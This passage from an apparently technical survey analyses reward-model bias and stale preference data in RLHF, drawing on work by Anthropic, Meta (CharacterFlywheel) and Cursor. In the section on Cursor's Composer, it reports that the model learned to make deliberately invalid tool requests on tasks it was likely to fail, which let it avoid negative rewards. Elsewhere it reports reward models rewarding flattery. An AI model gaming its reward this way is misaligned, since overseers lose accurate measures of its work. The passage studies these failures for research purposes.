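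Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use two kinds of altered answer pairs. Some change an answer's length but keep its meaning, while others keep the length but remove or falsify details. If a reward model prefers a long answer to a short one but usually changes its choice when the lengths are altered, they conclude that it chose by length. They then cut the long answer to the length of the short one and train the reward model to prefer the short one. They report less length bias and more concise policies. The new label depends on the reward model judging content well when lengths are equal, which is doubtful if it had mostly learned to reward length.

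### Some questions need long answers

Some of the link between length and preference is justified, because a question about how to file a tax return needs a longer answer than one about the capital of France. All these repairs treat the link as an error. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a similar point about language models as judges, dividing an answer's appeal into a part unrelated to length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which grows with length.

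Suppose half of the questions in a dataset are complicated and the longer answer wins 80% of the time, while the other half are simple and it wins 40% of the time. Overall it wins 60%. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of question apart would learn these bonuses for the longer answer:

| Training method | Complicated questions | Simple questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as collected | +1.39 | −0.41 |
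| Pairs balanced so that longer answers win half the time | +0.98 | −0.81 |
| Separate length score, then discarded | +0.90 | −0.90 |

Both repairs subtract roughly the average benefit of length from the reward for every answer, so the reward is now higher for answers that are too short for either kind of question. If a reward model couldn't distinguish the two kinds, its length bonus would fall from +0.41 on all questions to zero, and it would lose its only signal that complicated questions need longer answers.

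If the overall 60% came from raters who liked padding, the subtraction would be correct. The length statistics would be the same if long answers won because the questions required them, so developers need altered pairs or careful raters to distinguish the two cases. When the question requires a long answer, the preference also stays valid for better models, since they still have to cover the same material.

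### When the error moves to another attribute

Reducing one preference can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after other researchers trained it to resist several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a more serious case when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each setting:

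| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that shorter answers have less room for hedging, and that reward models already favour confident wording, as Leng and colleagues had found. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

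Stated confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so part of the damage may come from the policy leaving out useful content. The penalty was also severe. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer with 100 extra tokens needs an eight-point lead to break even, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means winning all but one of about 3,000 comparisons. A milder correction might do less harm, but the experiment shows that a policy can get worse even when its answers get shorter as intended.

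A simplified case shows why the error moves. If length and confidence are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, and the reward depends on them linearly, a penalty of $w$ per token changes the best policy's average confidence by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{w}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})$$

If the starting model's longer answers hedge more, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, so penalising length raises confidence. The same penalty would lower confidence if the model's longer answers were more confident.

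Developers can't detect this effect by testing the repaired reward model on a fixed set of pairs, because the covariance is a property of the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which every test on the fixed answers gives identical results, even a test that uses each answer's true quality. After training, one policy improves with no side effects, one improves but gains another bias, one swaps one bias for another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far.

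Lamparth and colleagues also retested, on five reward models, a published method for removing length bias. When all answers were pooled, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. None of the 30 papers on such repairs that they reviewed had the measurements needed to rule out that the repair had replaced one bias with another. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

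## New preference data every round at Anthropic and Meta

Most repairs to public datasets rework existing answers. A developer with its own labelers can instead sample new answers from the latest policy, as OpenAI did with its summarisers in 2019 and 2020. Anthropic and Meta later did the same for chat assistants on a larger scale. Researchers call these repeated rounds *iterated RLHF*.

### Five weeks of updates at Anthropic

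Bai and colleagues started collecting new data because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They had split their existing comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimisation. The researchers suspected that the reward models had been trained on too few good answers to distinguish between them.

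They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 they had from the first assistant. Another 52,000 came from a system that used rejection sampling to pick the best of several answers from the first assistant, usually 16.

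RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which gives workers less to compare. To keep the answers varied, Bai and colleagues showed workers answers from several saved versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. Comparing the versions also let the researchers measure progress.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final assistants to ones trained only on the older data. But the final assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness alone. They trained one policy against a reward model fitted to the 44,000 original comparisons, and another against a reward model fitted to about 15,000 each of original, best-of-many and refreshed comparisons. All other settings were the same, and workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

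The improvement therefore can't be explained by having more data, but it may not be explained by newer policies either. A third of the mixture came from the best-of-many system, whose answers were written by the original assistant. A run with only original and best-of-many data would have shown how much the data from newer policies added. The labelers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their work probably improved, so the newer labels may have been more careful. Each dataset had only one training run.

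Other results from the project suggest that reward models can tolerate some mismatch between the policy and the model that generated the preference data. Nearly all the comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, yet policies more than fifty times smaller improved when trained on them. Their training was less stable, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch. But these policies were weaker than the models that generated the data, whereas preference data become stale when the policy grows stronger than those models.

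Refreshing the preference data also didn't make the reward model's forecasts accurate. The final reward model still predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of stored conversations with other models, while in the human tests the models being compared wrote every reply. The prompts in a chat dataset can therefore become outdated as well as the answers, because they contain replies from older models.

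### Harder choices or outdated preferences?

The final reward model predicted 74% of the labels for the original data, 70% for the best-of-many data and 67% for the refreshed data, all on pairs held back from training. Because this model had trained on all three kinds of data, the drop doesn't show whether the older preferences had gone stale. One could test for staleness by training a reward model only on old pairs and then trying it on new ones, as *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) did for Meta's character chatbots.

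Bai and colleagues concluded that the choices had become harder. When they looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, they similarly found that the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Good answers tend to be close in quality, and telling them apart may take more ability. The reward model had also seen fewer good answers.

A fairly small narrowing of the quality gap between paired answers could explain the whole drop in accuracy from 74% to 67%, even if people's preferences and how well the reward model had learned them stayed the same. If every pair had the same gap and the reward model judged it perfectly, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the gap at 1.05 points for 74% accuracy and 0.71 points for 67%, a decrease of about a third.

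The figures don't rule out some influence from old preferences, since the older helpfulness pairs outnumbered the refreshed ones by more than four to one. In the copying example, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of early and late pairs would predict 83% of the early labels but only 32% of the late ones. Anthropic's reward model had no such drop, but a milder bias that affected only a few pairs would be hard to detect in an average.

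### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection of 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta gathered in 14 weekly batches and used to train five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. After training a new version, Meta sampled the next round's answers from both that version and the previous one, which made the answers more varied and helped it check for regressions.

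Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, so the second half of the batches supplied 80% of the pairs and the last four supplied 55%. Growth like this reduces the influence of early answers even if developers keep every pair. In the copying example, new pairs had to make up about 65% of the pool before the bonus for copying turned negative. If the model had improved halfway through, new pairs would have passed that share with batches that grew like Meta's, but not with batches of equal size.

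Reward models became more accurate as Meta added each week's data, and GPT-4 preferred the final chat model to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Neither result isolates the benefit of new answers, because the amount of data was also growing. Meta also changed the training algorithm after the fourth version, and it doesn't report a comparison with a version trained without refreshed data.

### The evidence for rapid decay

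Touvron and colleagues justify the weekly collection by saying that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on samples from the new policy. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so it could have measured this by testing early reward models on comparisons from later batches. The paper reports no such measurement and instead cites *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020), which studied a different kind of model.

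Their model was a *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish human-written text from generated text. They trained it on human summaries and on summaries that a language model had generated at a temperature of 1, then tested it on other generated summaries. A perfect discriminator would give all of these a 0% chance of being human:

| Source of the generated summaries | Average estimated chance of being human |
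|---|---|
| Same model, temperature 1 | 23% |
| Earlier version of the model, temperature 1 | 31% |
| Same model, temperature 0 | 76% |

The discriminator did much worse when the temperature changed, but only slightly worse when the samples came from an earlier version of the model. That version was only one pass through the training data behind, so a larger gap might have mattered more. The test also tried a new discriminator on old samples, while Meta's concern was about using an old one on new samples.

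The discriminator's accuracy dropped on the model's earlier samples, so Scialom and colleagues drew 1% of its training examples from a store of recent samples. Their results support varied sampling and keeping some old data at least as strongly as collecting new data every week.

The evidence had not become much clearer by 2026. Lambert writes that the need for on-policy preference data is "not well documented", although developers' reports of several successful rounds are consistent with such a need. Lambert also cites research that found on-policy data particularly important compared with popular datasets that pool answers from many models.

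### More near-ties as answers improve

Over Meta's 14 batches, labelers more often rated the better answer only "negligibly better" or said they were unsure, and less often rated it "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving models, since it is harder to choose between two good answers. That is probably the main reason, but the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and longer answers take more effort to compare. Meta also asked labelers to write progressively harder prompts, which could have made the choice harder or easier, because both models may fail on a hard prompt or only one may.

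The strength of a preference makes a large difference to a reward model's accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness data, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the labelers on 80.7% of pairs with a significantly better answer, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties. The table shows how a change in the mix, with invented shares, would lower its average accuracy:

| Labelers' rating of the winner | Accuracy | Early share | Late share |
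|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 20% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The same reward model would appear to lose six points of accuracy between the early and late batches. Anyone who tests an old reward model on new pairs therefore has to account for the strength of the preferences before attributing a drop in accuracy to staleness.

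Developers have handled weak preferences differently. Anthropic discarded the weakest ones. For Llama 2, Meta kept them but added a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is zero for near-ties and larger for clearer preferences, so the reward model has to score two answers further apart when one is significantly better. The larger of two sets of margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta also discarded all pairs in which the winner was only slightly or marginally better.

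Discarding near-ties removes many noisy labels, but it may also remove the pairs that could correct an outdated preference. In the copying example, labelers chose the paraphrase 70% of the time when both summaries were accurate or both inaccurate. Suppose they rated these as weak preferences and the developers discarded them. The bonus for copying would change as follows:

| Data | All pairs | Without equally accurate pairs |
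|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.58 | +4.33 |
| Late | −0.76 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of early and late pairs, before discarding | +0.30 | +2.64 |

In the remaining late pairs, copies win exactly half the time, so no amount of this new data could make the combined bonus negative. The experiments by Moya and colleagues are consistent with this, since adding ties made their models rely less on irrelevant features. The example again assumes a reward model that can't detect accuracy, and real near-ties may contain more noise than useful preference. Comparing reward models trained with and without near-ties on pairs matched for quality would show which effect is larger.

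### Keeping or discarding old batches

Anthropic and Meta both kept old comparisons when they trained new reward models. Meta also kept data from other developers' models. It had first trained Llama 2's reward models on public datasets, about 1.5 million comparisons in total, while its own labelers were starting work. Touvron and colleagues later saw no harm from these datasets and kept them in the mixture, hoping the data would help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the policy to exploit.

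They give no figures for this, and average accuracy could hide a small bonus like the length bonus that policy training exaggerated in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

Meta did find harm from discarding old model answers, as opposed to old preference pairs. For most of Llama 2's development, it trained the policy by rejection sampling, in which each version learned to reproduce the answers that the reward model scored highest. Version 3 learned only from version 2's answers, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Touvron and colleagues then added the best answers from all previous rounds. They say this fixed the problem, but again they give no figures.

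Each new version started again from the base model, so a skill that was rare in the latest answers could easily fade. This is a good reason to keep old answers for a policy to imitate. It is a weaker reason to keep them for a reward model, which only learns to rank answers.

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of training, each with newly labelled pairs from several of the latest models. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, except weak preferences, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Meta said the recent pairs better matched the answers of the policy being trained.

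The split makes sense because a reward model and a policy use preference pairs differently. The reward model only has to learn a ranking, and old labels stay correct. It also benefits from variety, because Meta used it to select the best of 10 to 30 answers on a wide range of prompts, and because a policy may repeat old mistakes that appear only in early batches.

DPO changes the probabilities of the stored answers directly. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero. One small training step on a pair then moves the policy in the direction

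$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The factor $\beta/2$ is the same for every pair, whether the policy often gives such answers or almost never does. An old pair about a mistake that the policy no longer makes therefore gets as much weight as a new pair about a mistake it still makes.

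Meta's version of DPO gave developers another reason to avoid old pairs, because it included an extra term, with a weight of 0.2, that trained the policy to reproduce the winning answer. The winner of an old pair may be worse than what the current policy would write, so imitating it could undo some of the policy's progress. A reward model trained on the same pair would learn only that the winner was better than the losing answer.

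The case for training the reward model on all the data depends on how well that model can judge quality, because in the earlier example an equal mix of old and new pairs still left a bonus for copying. Using only recent pairs for DPO would not fully protect a policy from such a bias, because Meta's reward model also chose many of the answers that Llama 3 learned to imitate before DPO. Meta did not publish a comparison of this split with the alternatives, but later controlled experiments have compared old and new pairs for DPO.

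*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) offers some direct evidence for mixing old and new data, using automatic labels instead of human ones. The researchers updated a reward model on pairs from the first round of policy training, on pairs that compared the policy's answers before and after an update, or on both. The policy performed best when the reward model was updated on both. With only the newer comparisons, the reward model became slightly worse, although the policy declined less. These results cover only a few rounds, so they don't show whether first-round pairs would still help after the policy had improved a great deal.

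Developers may also discard early batches for reasons unrelated to the policy. Lambert says they should expect to throw out more data for poor quality in the first weeks of a contract, while the buyer and vendor are still settling their goals and methods. If a reward model improves after its developers drop old batches, the improvement may come from better labels.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

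Recent practice is hard to establish. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. Existing reports describe very different approaches, several of which don't involve a new round of human comparisons.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for tuning language models, uses no new labels. Its developers took prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, sampled new answers from their own policy, and scored them with a fixed public reward model and a length penalty. Training did not use the old answers or labels, so weaknesses in the 2022 assistant's answers could not enter through them. But the reward model can still reflect preferences from the pairs used to train it, and sampling new answers doesn't update it.

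*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets and from in-house data. Some of the in-house pairs set a bad answer from a strong model against a good answer from a weaker one. The developers could get the bad answer by, for example, giving the strong model a slightly different question, so that its answer was off topic. A reward model can't find the better answer in these pairs by recognising the stronger model's style, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues had found in PRISM. Developers can create such pairs without waiting for a better policy.

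*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its developers tried to remove their reward model's preference for length before training the policy, using more varied training data and deliberately difficult examples. This often failed once policy training began. They therefore monitored the policy and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without better results or deeper reasoning. This can catch a preference that causes trouble only after the policy changes, provided the developers already know which attribute to watch.

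Meta has continued to combine old and new batches. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that its reward models kept their accuracy on earlier batches as Meta added newer ones.

The coding tool Cursor has the shortest cycles, and it learns from its users' reactions instead of paid comparisons. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training a model that suggests code as people type. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The developers say that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labelers.

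Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and could release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, and that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation. They report improvements over an earlier version but do not compare the short cycle with a slower one.

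Composer learned two bad habits even from data this fresh. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

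## Old reward models tested on newer data: Meta's character chatbots

Meta tested its old reward models on newer preference pairs in *CharacterFlywheel*, a March 2026 paper on its chatbots that play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1, and released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

Labelers read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked two replies by how engaging they were. For *static* data, the conversation came from stored logs. For *interactive* data, the labelers chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies at each turn. The replies came from a pool of policies or from a model prompted to rewrite a reply. Meta filtered the pairs by their differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not rely on either.

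### Four reward models and four batches

Meta trained each reward model on all the data available by a certain date in 2024, then measured how often it agreed with the labels in four batches. These are the results for static data:

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
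| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the next batch. On interactive data, it fell from 60.8% on the model's own batch to 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the later ones, which is no better than guessing.

Harder choices may have lowered scores for Anthropic's assistant, but they can't explain these drops. Reward models trained on the later static batches scored 72% to 75% on them, about the same as on the September batch. The later labels were therefore just as predictable, but the September model had not learned to predict them.

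But the drop doesn't grow with time. On static data, reward models averaged 58.3% on the first batch after their training, 55.7% on the second and 57.5% on the third. If the policy's gradual improvement had been making the old preferences wrong, accuracy should have kept falling. It seems more likely that each of the four batches had its own peculiarities.

It would help to tell these apart if Meta trained a reward model only on the December batch and tested it on the September one. A score of about 57% would mean that the batches simply differ, whichever came first. The published results can't show this because every later reward model had also trained on the earlier data. The paper also doesn't explain how Meta separated test pairs from training pairs. If replies from the same conversation ended up in both, the scores on each model's own batches would be too high and the drops exaggerated.

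### Missing coverage or reversed preferences

An old reward model can fail on new pairs because they differ in ways the old pairs never covered, so its training gives it no basis for ranking them. It can also fail because a preference it learned now favors the wrong answer. Only the second failure matches the copying example.

The retrained reward models are evidence for the first. The December model, trained on all four batches, scored 74.2% on both the newest batch and the oldest. The September model had scored 72.5% on the oldest. If the new labels had contradicted the old ones, training on them should have lowered accuracy on the old batch. Meta attributes the compatibility to changing its labelling guidelines as little as possible.

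The "all data" scores are close to what we would expect if the December batch made up about 12% of the test pairs. If its share of the training data was similar, a small addition raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2%. In the copying example, if new pairs made up 12% of the pool, the reward model would still give a bonus of +1.20 for copying and get 68% of the late pairs wrong. Such a small share of new data could not have corrected a single reversed rule of that kind.

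A reward model can learn opposite preferences, though, if it can distinguish the contexts where each applies. Anthropic's reward models did this with helpfulness and red-teaming data. Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward model might similarly detect the style of older replies and score them by older rules. The retraining results make missing coverage the more likely explanation, but they don't rule out reversed preferences.

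Nor does an accuracy near 50% rule them out, because it is an average. Two very different situations would both produce the September model's 57.2% on the October batch:

| Situation | Pairs where the old preferences work | Remaining pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | 32% of pairs, 72.5% accuracy | 68% of pairs, 50% accuracy (guessing) | 57.2% |
| Reversed preferences | 66% of pairs, 72.5% accuracy | 34% of pairs, 27.5% accuracy (wrong way round) | 57.2% |

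Training a policy against this reward model adds noise on most prompts if coverage is missing, but pushes the policy in the wrong direction on a third of prompts if preferences have reversed.

### Breaking accuracy down by attribute

To find reversals, developers would need to examine one attribute at a time. For emojis, they would take the pairs in which one reply has more emojis, and count how often the labelers and the old reward model chose it in each batch. If the reward model chose it 70% of the time in both September and December, while the labelers went from 65% to 40%, the labelers' preference would have reversed. If the labelers had only dropped to 50%, they would no longer have preferred either more or fewer emojis.

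*Feedback Forensics* provides a tool for the labelers' half of this comparison. It scores how strongly a dataset favours an attribute:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in the attribute. The other factor, $\kappa$, measures agreement beyond chance and equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer with more of the attribute wins. If 40% of pairs differ in emojis, the invented figures above give a strength of +0.12 in September and −0.08 in December. Meta probably has the data, because it already compares such features between chosen and rejected replies to catch unwanted habits. It hasn't published the results by batch.

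A breakdown by which answer *won* is less informative. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) report that a reward model trained on answers from ChatGPT, Llama, Mistral and other models agreed with human labels on only 56% of pairs from their own model. They also tested a reward model separately on pairs where the better answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. For summaries, it was right 71.7% of the time when the longer one was better and 33.7% when the shorter one was. When the shorter answer was better, it was right less than half the time in seven of ten task types.

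These results show that an unremarkable average can hide large, systematic errors. But any reward model that favors long answers will do badly on pairs chosen because the short answer won, even if long answers usually win in both the old and the new data. Labelers' preference for length has reversed only if they now choose the shorter answer more often than not.

Statisticians have a more general method. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in a model's error between old data $P$ and new data $Q$ into three parts. They use a third set of cases, $S$, weighted towards the kinds that are common in both:

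$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar cases}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed link to the label}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

$R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the model's error rates on cases with given features in the old and new data. Reversed preferences would appear in the middle part and missing coverage in the last. To find cases common to both datasets, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old data from new, and give more weight to cases it can't confidently assign to either.

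The answer depends on which features the developers record. In the copying example, if they record only which summary is the copy, old and new pairs look identical, because every pair contains one copy and one paraphrase. The whole fall from 83% to 32% then counts as a change in the link between features and labels. If they also record whether each summary is accurate, that link stays the same, and the fall comes from a different mix of pairs, with far more in which both summaries are accurate. The useful features for a developer worried about stale preferences are therefore the ones that the reward model can easily detect.

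Newer methods could narrow the search. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a way to find subgroups with large performance drops, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a way to identify the features whose relation to the label has changed.

The type of reward model may matter too. Meta's published scores are for *pointwise* models, which score one reply at a time, but Meta also trained *pairwise* models, which read both replies and pick one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that pairwise models should depend much less on which policy wrote the answers, because an ideal one learns only which of two answers people prefer. This argument assumes that the model represents preferences well. In the copying example, a pairwise model that couldn't detect accuracy would still learn that copies win 83% of the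 time. Testing Meta's pairwise models on the same batches would show whether their performance drops less on newer data.

### What else changed between the batches

Even a clear reversal would not prove that a better policy had caused it. The release dates suggest that version 9 was live when Meta completed the September batch, version 10 in October, version 11 in November and version 12 in December, although the paper doesn't say which versions wrote the replies in each batch. Several other things changed in the same months:

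- **Features.** Version 9 could generate images on request. Version 10, released a week after the September batch, could also decide to generate one unasked, so labelers may have been judging a new kind of reply.
- **Users and prompts.** Meta kept drawing conversations from recent traffic, which changed as people joined and created new characters.
- **Labelling questions.** Meta revised these in response to user feedback, new features and failures of the model. After version 12 it also changed the guidelines on emojis.
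- **Replies.** The pool of policies and the prompts for rewriting replies may have changed as well.

The labelers could also have changed their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this using 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that never changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when voters chose between two answers, they picked the stronger model just as often at the end as at the start. Meta's labelers were also choosing between answers, so rising standards alone are unlikely to explain why its reward models lost 15 points in a month. The votes do not show whether people changed their minds about particular attributes, such as emojis. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants' preferences shifted, and models trained on their earlier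 answers became less accurate.

Noise in the labels is another possible cause of low scores. Meta had three labelers judge each pair in a sample of user traffic. When tested against one label chosen at random, the newly trained pointwise reward models scored 59% to 60%, hardly better than the 59% of an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three labelers agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Tests on single labels can therefore hide much of what a reward model has learned. Noise pulls every score towards 50%, but it can't by itself explain why the old reward models did so much worse than the retrained ones on the same labels. Repeating the test on unanimous pairs would make any reversal easier to see, because the score could then fall further below 50%.

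### Version 12

Meta's clearest failure came in November 2024. Before releasing a new version, Meta's developers measure how often a reward model prefers its replies to the previous version's. They then run a week-long experiment with randomly chosen users to measure engagement *breadth*, which is how regularly people use the chatbots, and *depth*, which is how much people engage if they use them at all.

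Version 12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic from staff and contractors. In the experiment, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The decline in depth was small and barely distinguishable from zero, but the reward model had predicted a large improvement.

The developers concluded that they had optimised too hard, pushing the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The scores across batches fit this explanation. The November reward model, completed a week before the release, correctly predicted only 61.9% of static labels and 54.6% of interactive labels in the December batch. But the paper doesn't specify which reward model trained version 12, and the failure could be ordinary overoptimisation. The paper also doesn't show that a preference that was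 right for earlier versions had become wrong.

*CHARM* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared reward models' scores with Chatbot Arena rankings. The policies that the reward models overrated had all gone through preference tuning.

Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Its own results give little support for this limit. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic and raised depth by 18.2%. The paper says versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version, 8.8%. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and no more than 11 for any other version, though a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

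### Recent prompts

Meta also tested whether old prompts harm training. It trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. The gain in depth was larger than the gains five of the eight released versions made over their predecessors.

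In this training, the policy writes only the last reply, so the earlier replies in older conversations come from older models, a drawback that Anthropic's stored conversations shared. Older conversations may also cover topics that users have lost interest in. The experiment is good evidence for refreshing prompts, but it didn't vary the labels, so it doesn't show whether old preferences had become misleading.

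### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

A policy can pick up a habit that its reward model doesn't favour. To reduce emojis, Meta's developers removed them from every reply before the reward model scored it. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

They attribute the rise to the conversation history, since language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a run with emojis removed from the history as well. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to warm or excited wording, and the policy may have used more emojis when it wrote that way. Penalising length raised confidence in a similarly indirect way in the Llama experiments.

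Either way, a developer who sees emojis becoming more common can't conclude that the preference data reward them. If the history is the cause, new labels won't help, and Meta's solution also included cleaning up the prompts. The paper is also inconsistent about how common emojis were. It describes a spike in versions 11 and 12, but its appendix lists emojis in about 16% of those versions' replies, compared with 28% for version 1.

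### English replies to Hindi speakers

Poor handling of Hindi is the best candidate for a model weakness that passed into Meta's preference data. The chatbots often replied in English to Hindi messages or added unrequested translations. The developers found that the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra preference pairs to correct this and added examples to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

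The bias could have arisen in the same way as the preference for copying. If early versions wrote poor Hindi, their English replies would often have been better, and labelers could reasonably have chosen them. The reward model would then have learned to favour English and continued to favour it after the policy's Hindi improved. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't make this argument or report how well any version wrote Hindi.

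The Spanish figures count against this explanation. Version 13 replied in the right language to 62% of Hindi messages but only 58% of Spanish ones, although the model was presumably better at Spanish. A shortage of pairs in either language, or labelers who were more comfortable in English, would explain both figures. By version 15, the rates were 86% for Hindi and 98% for Spanish. To test the original explanation, Meta could check whether labelers chose English replies to Hindi prompts more often in pairs from early versions than in pairs from later ones.

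### Engagement and quality

All these results depend on the disputable assumption that engagement measures quality. People may use a chatbot more because it is good company, because it flatters them or because it takes longer to give them what they want. A version that answered a question in one turn instead of three could reduce depth while serving the user better.

Meta encountered part of this problem when it trained models to predict users' reactions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so these models learned to reward flattery. Meta decided not to train policies directly on these models' predictions. Paid labelers also tend to favour agreement, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

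The tests across batches are less affected because they measure only whether a reward model predicts the labels. But a reward model could predict every label correctly and still give higher scores to replies that are bad for users.

### Tests by other developers

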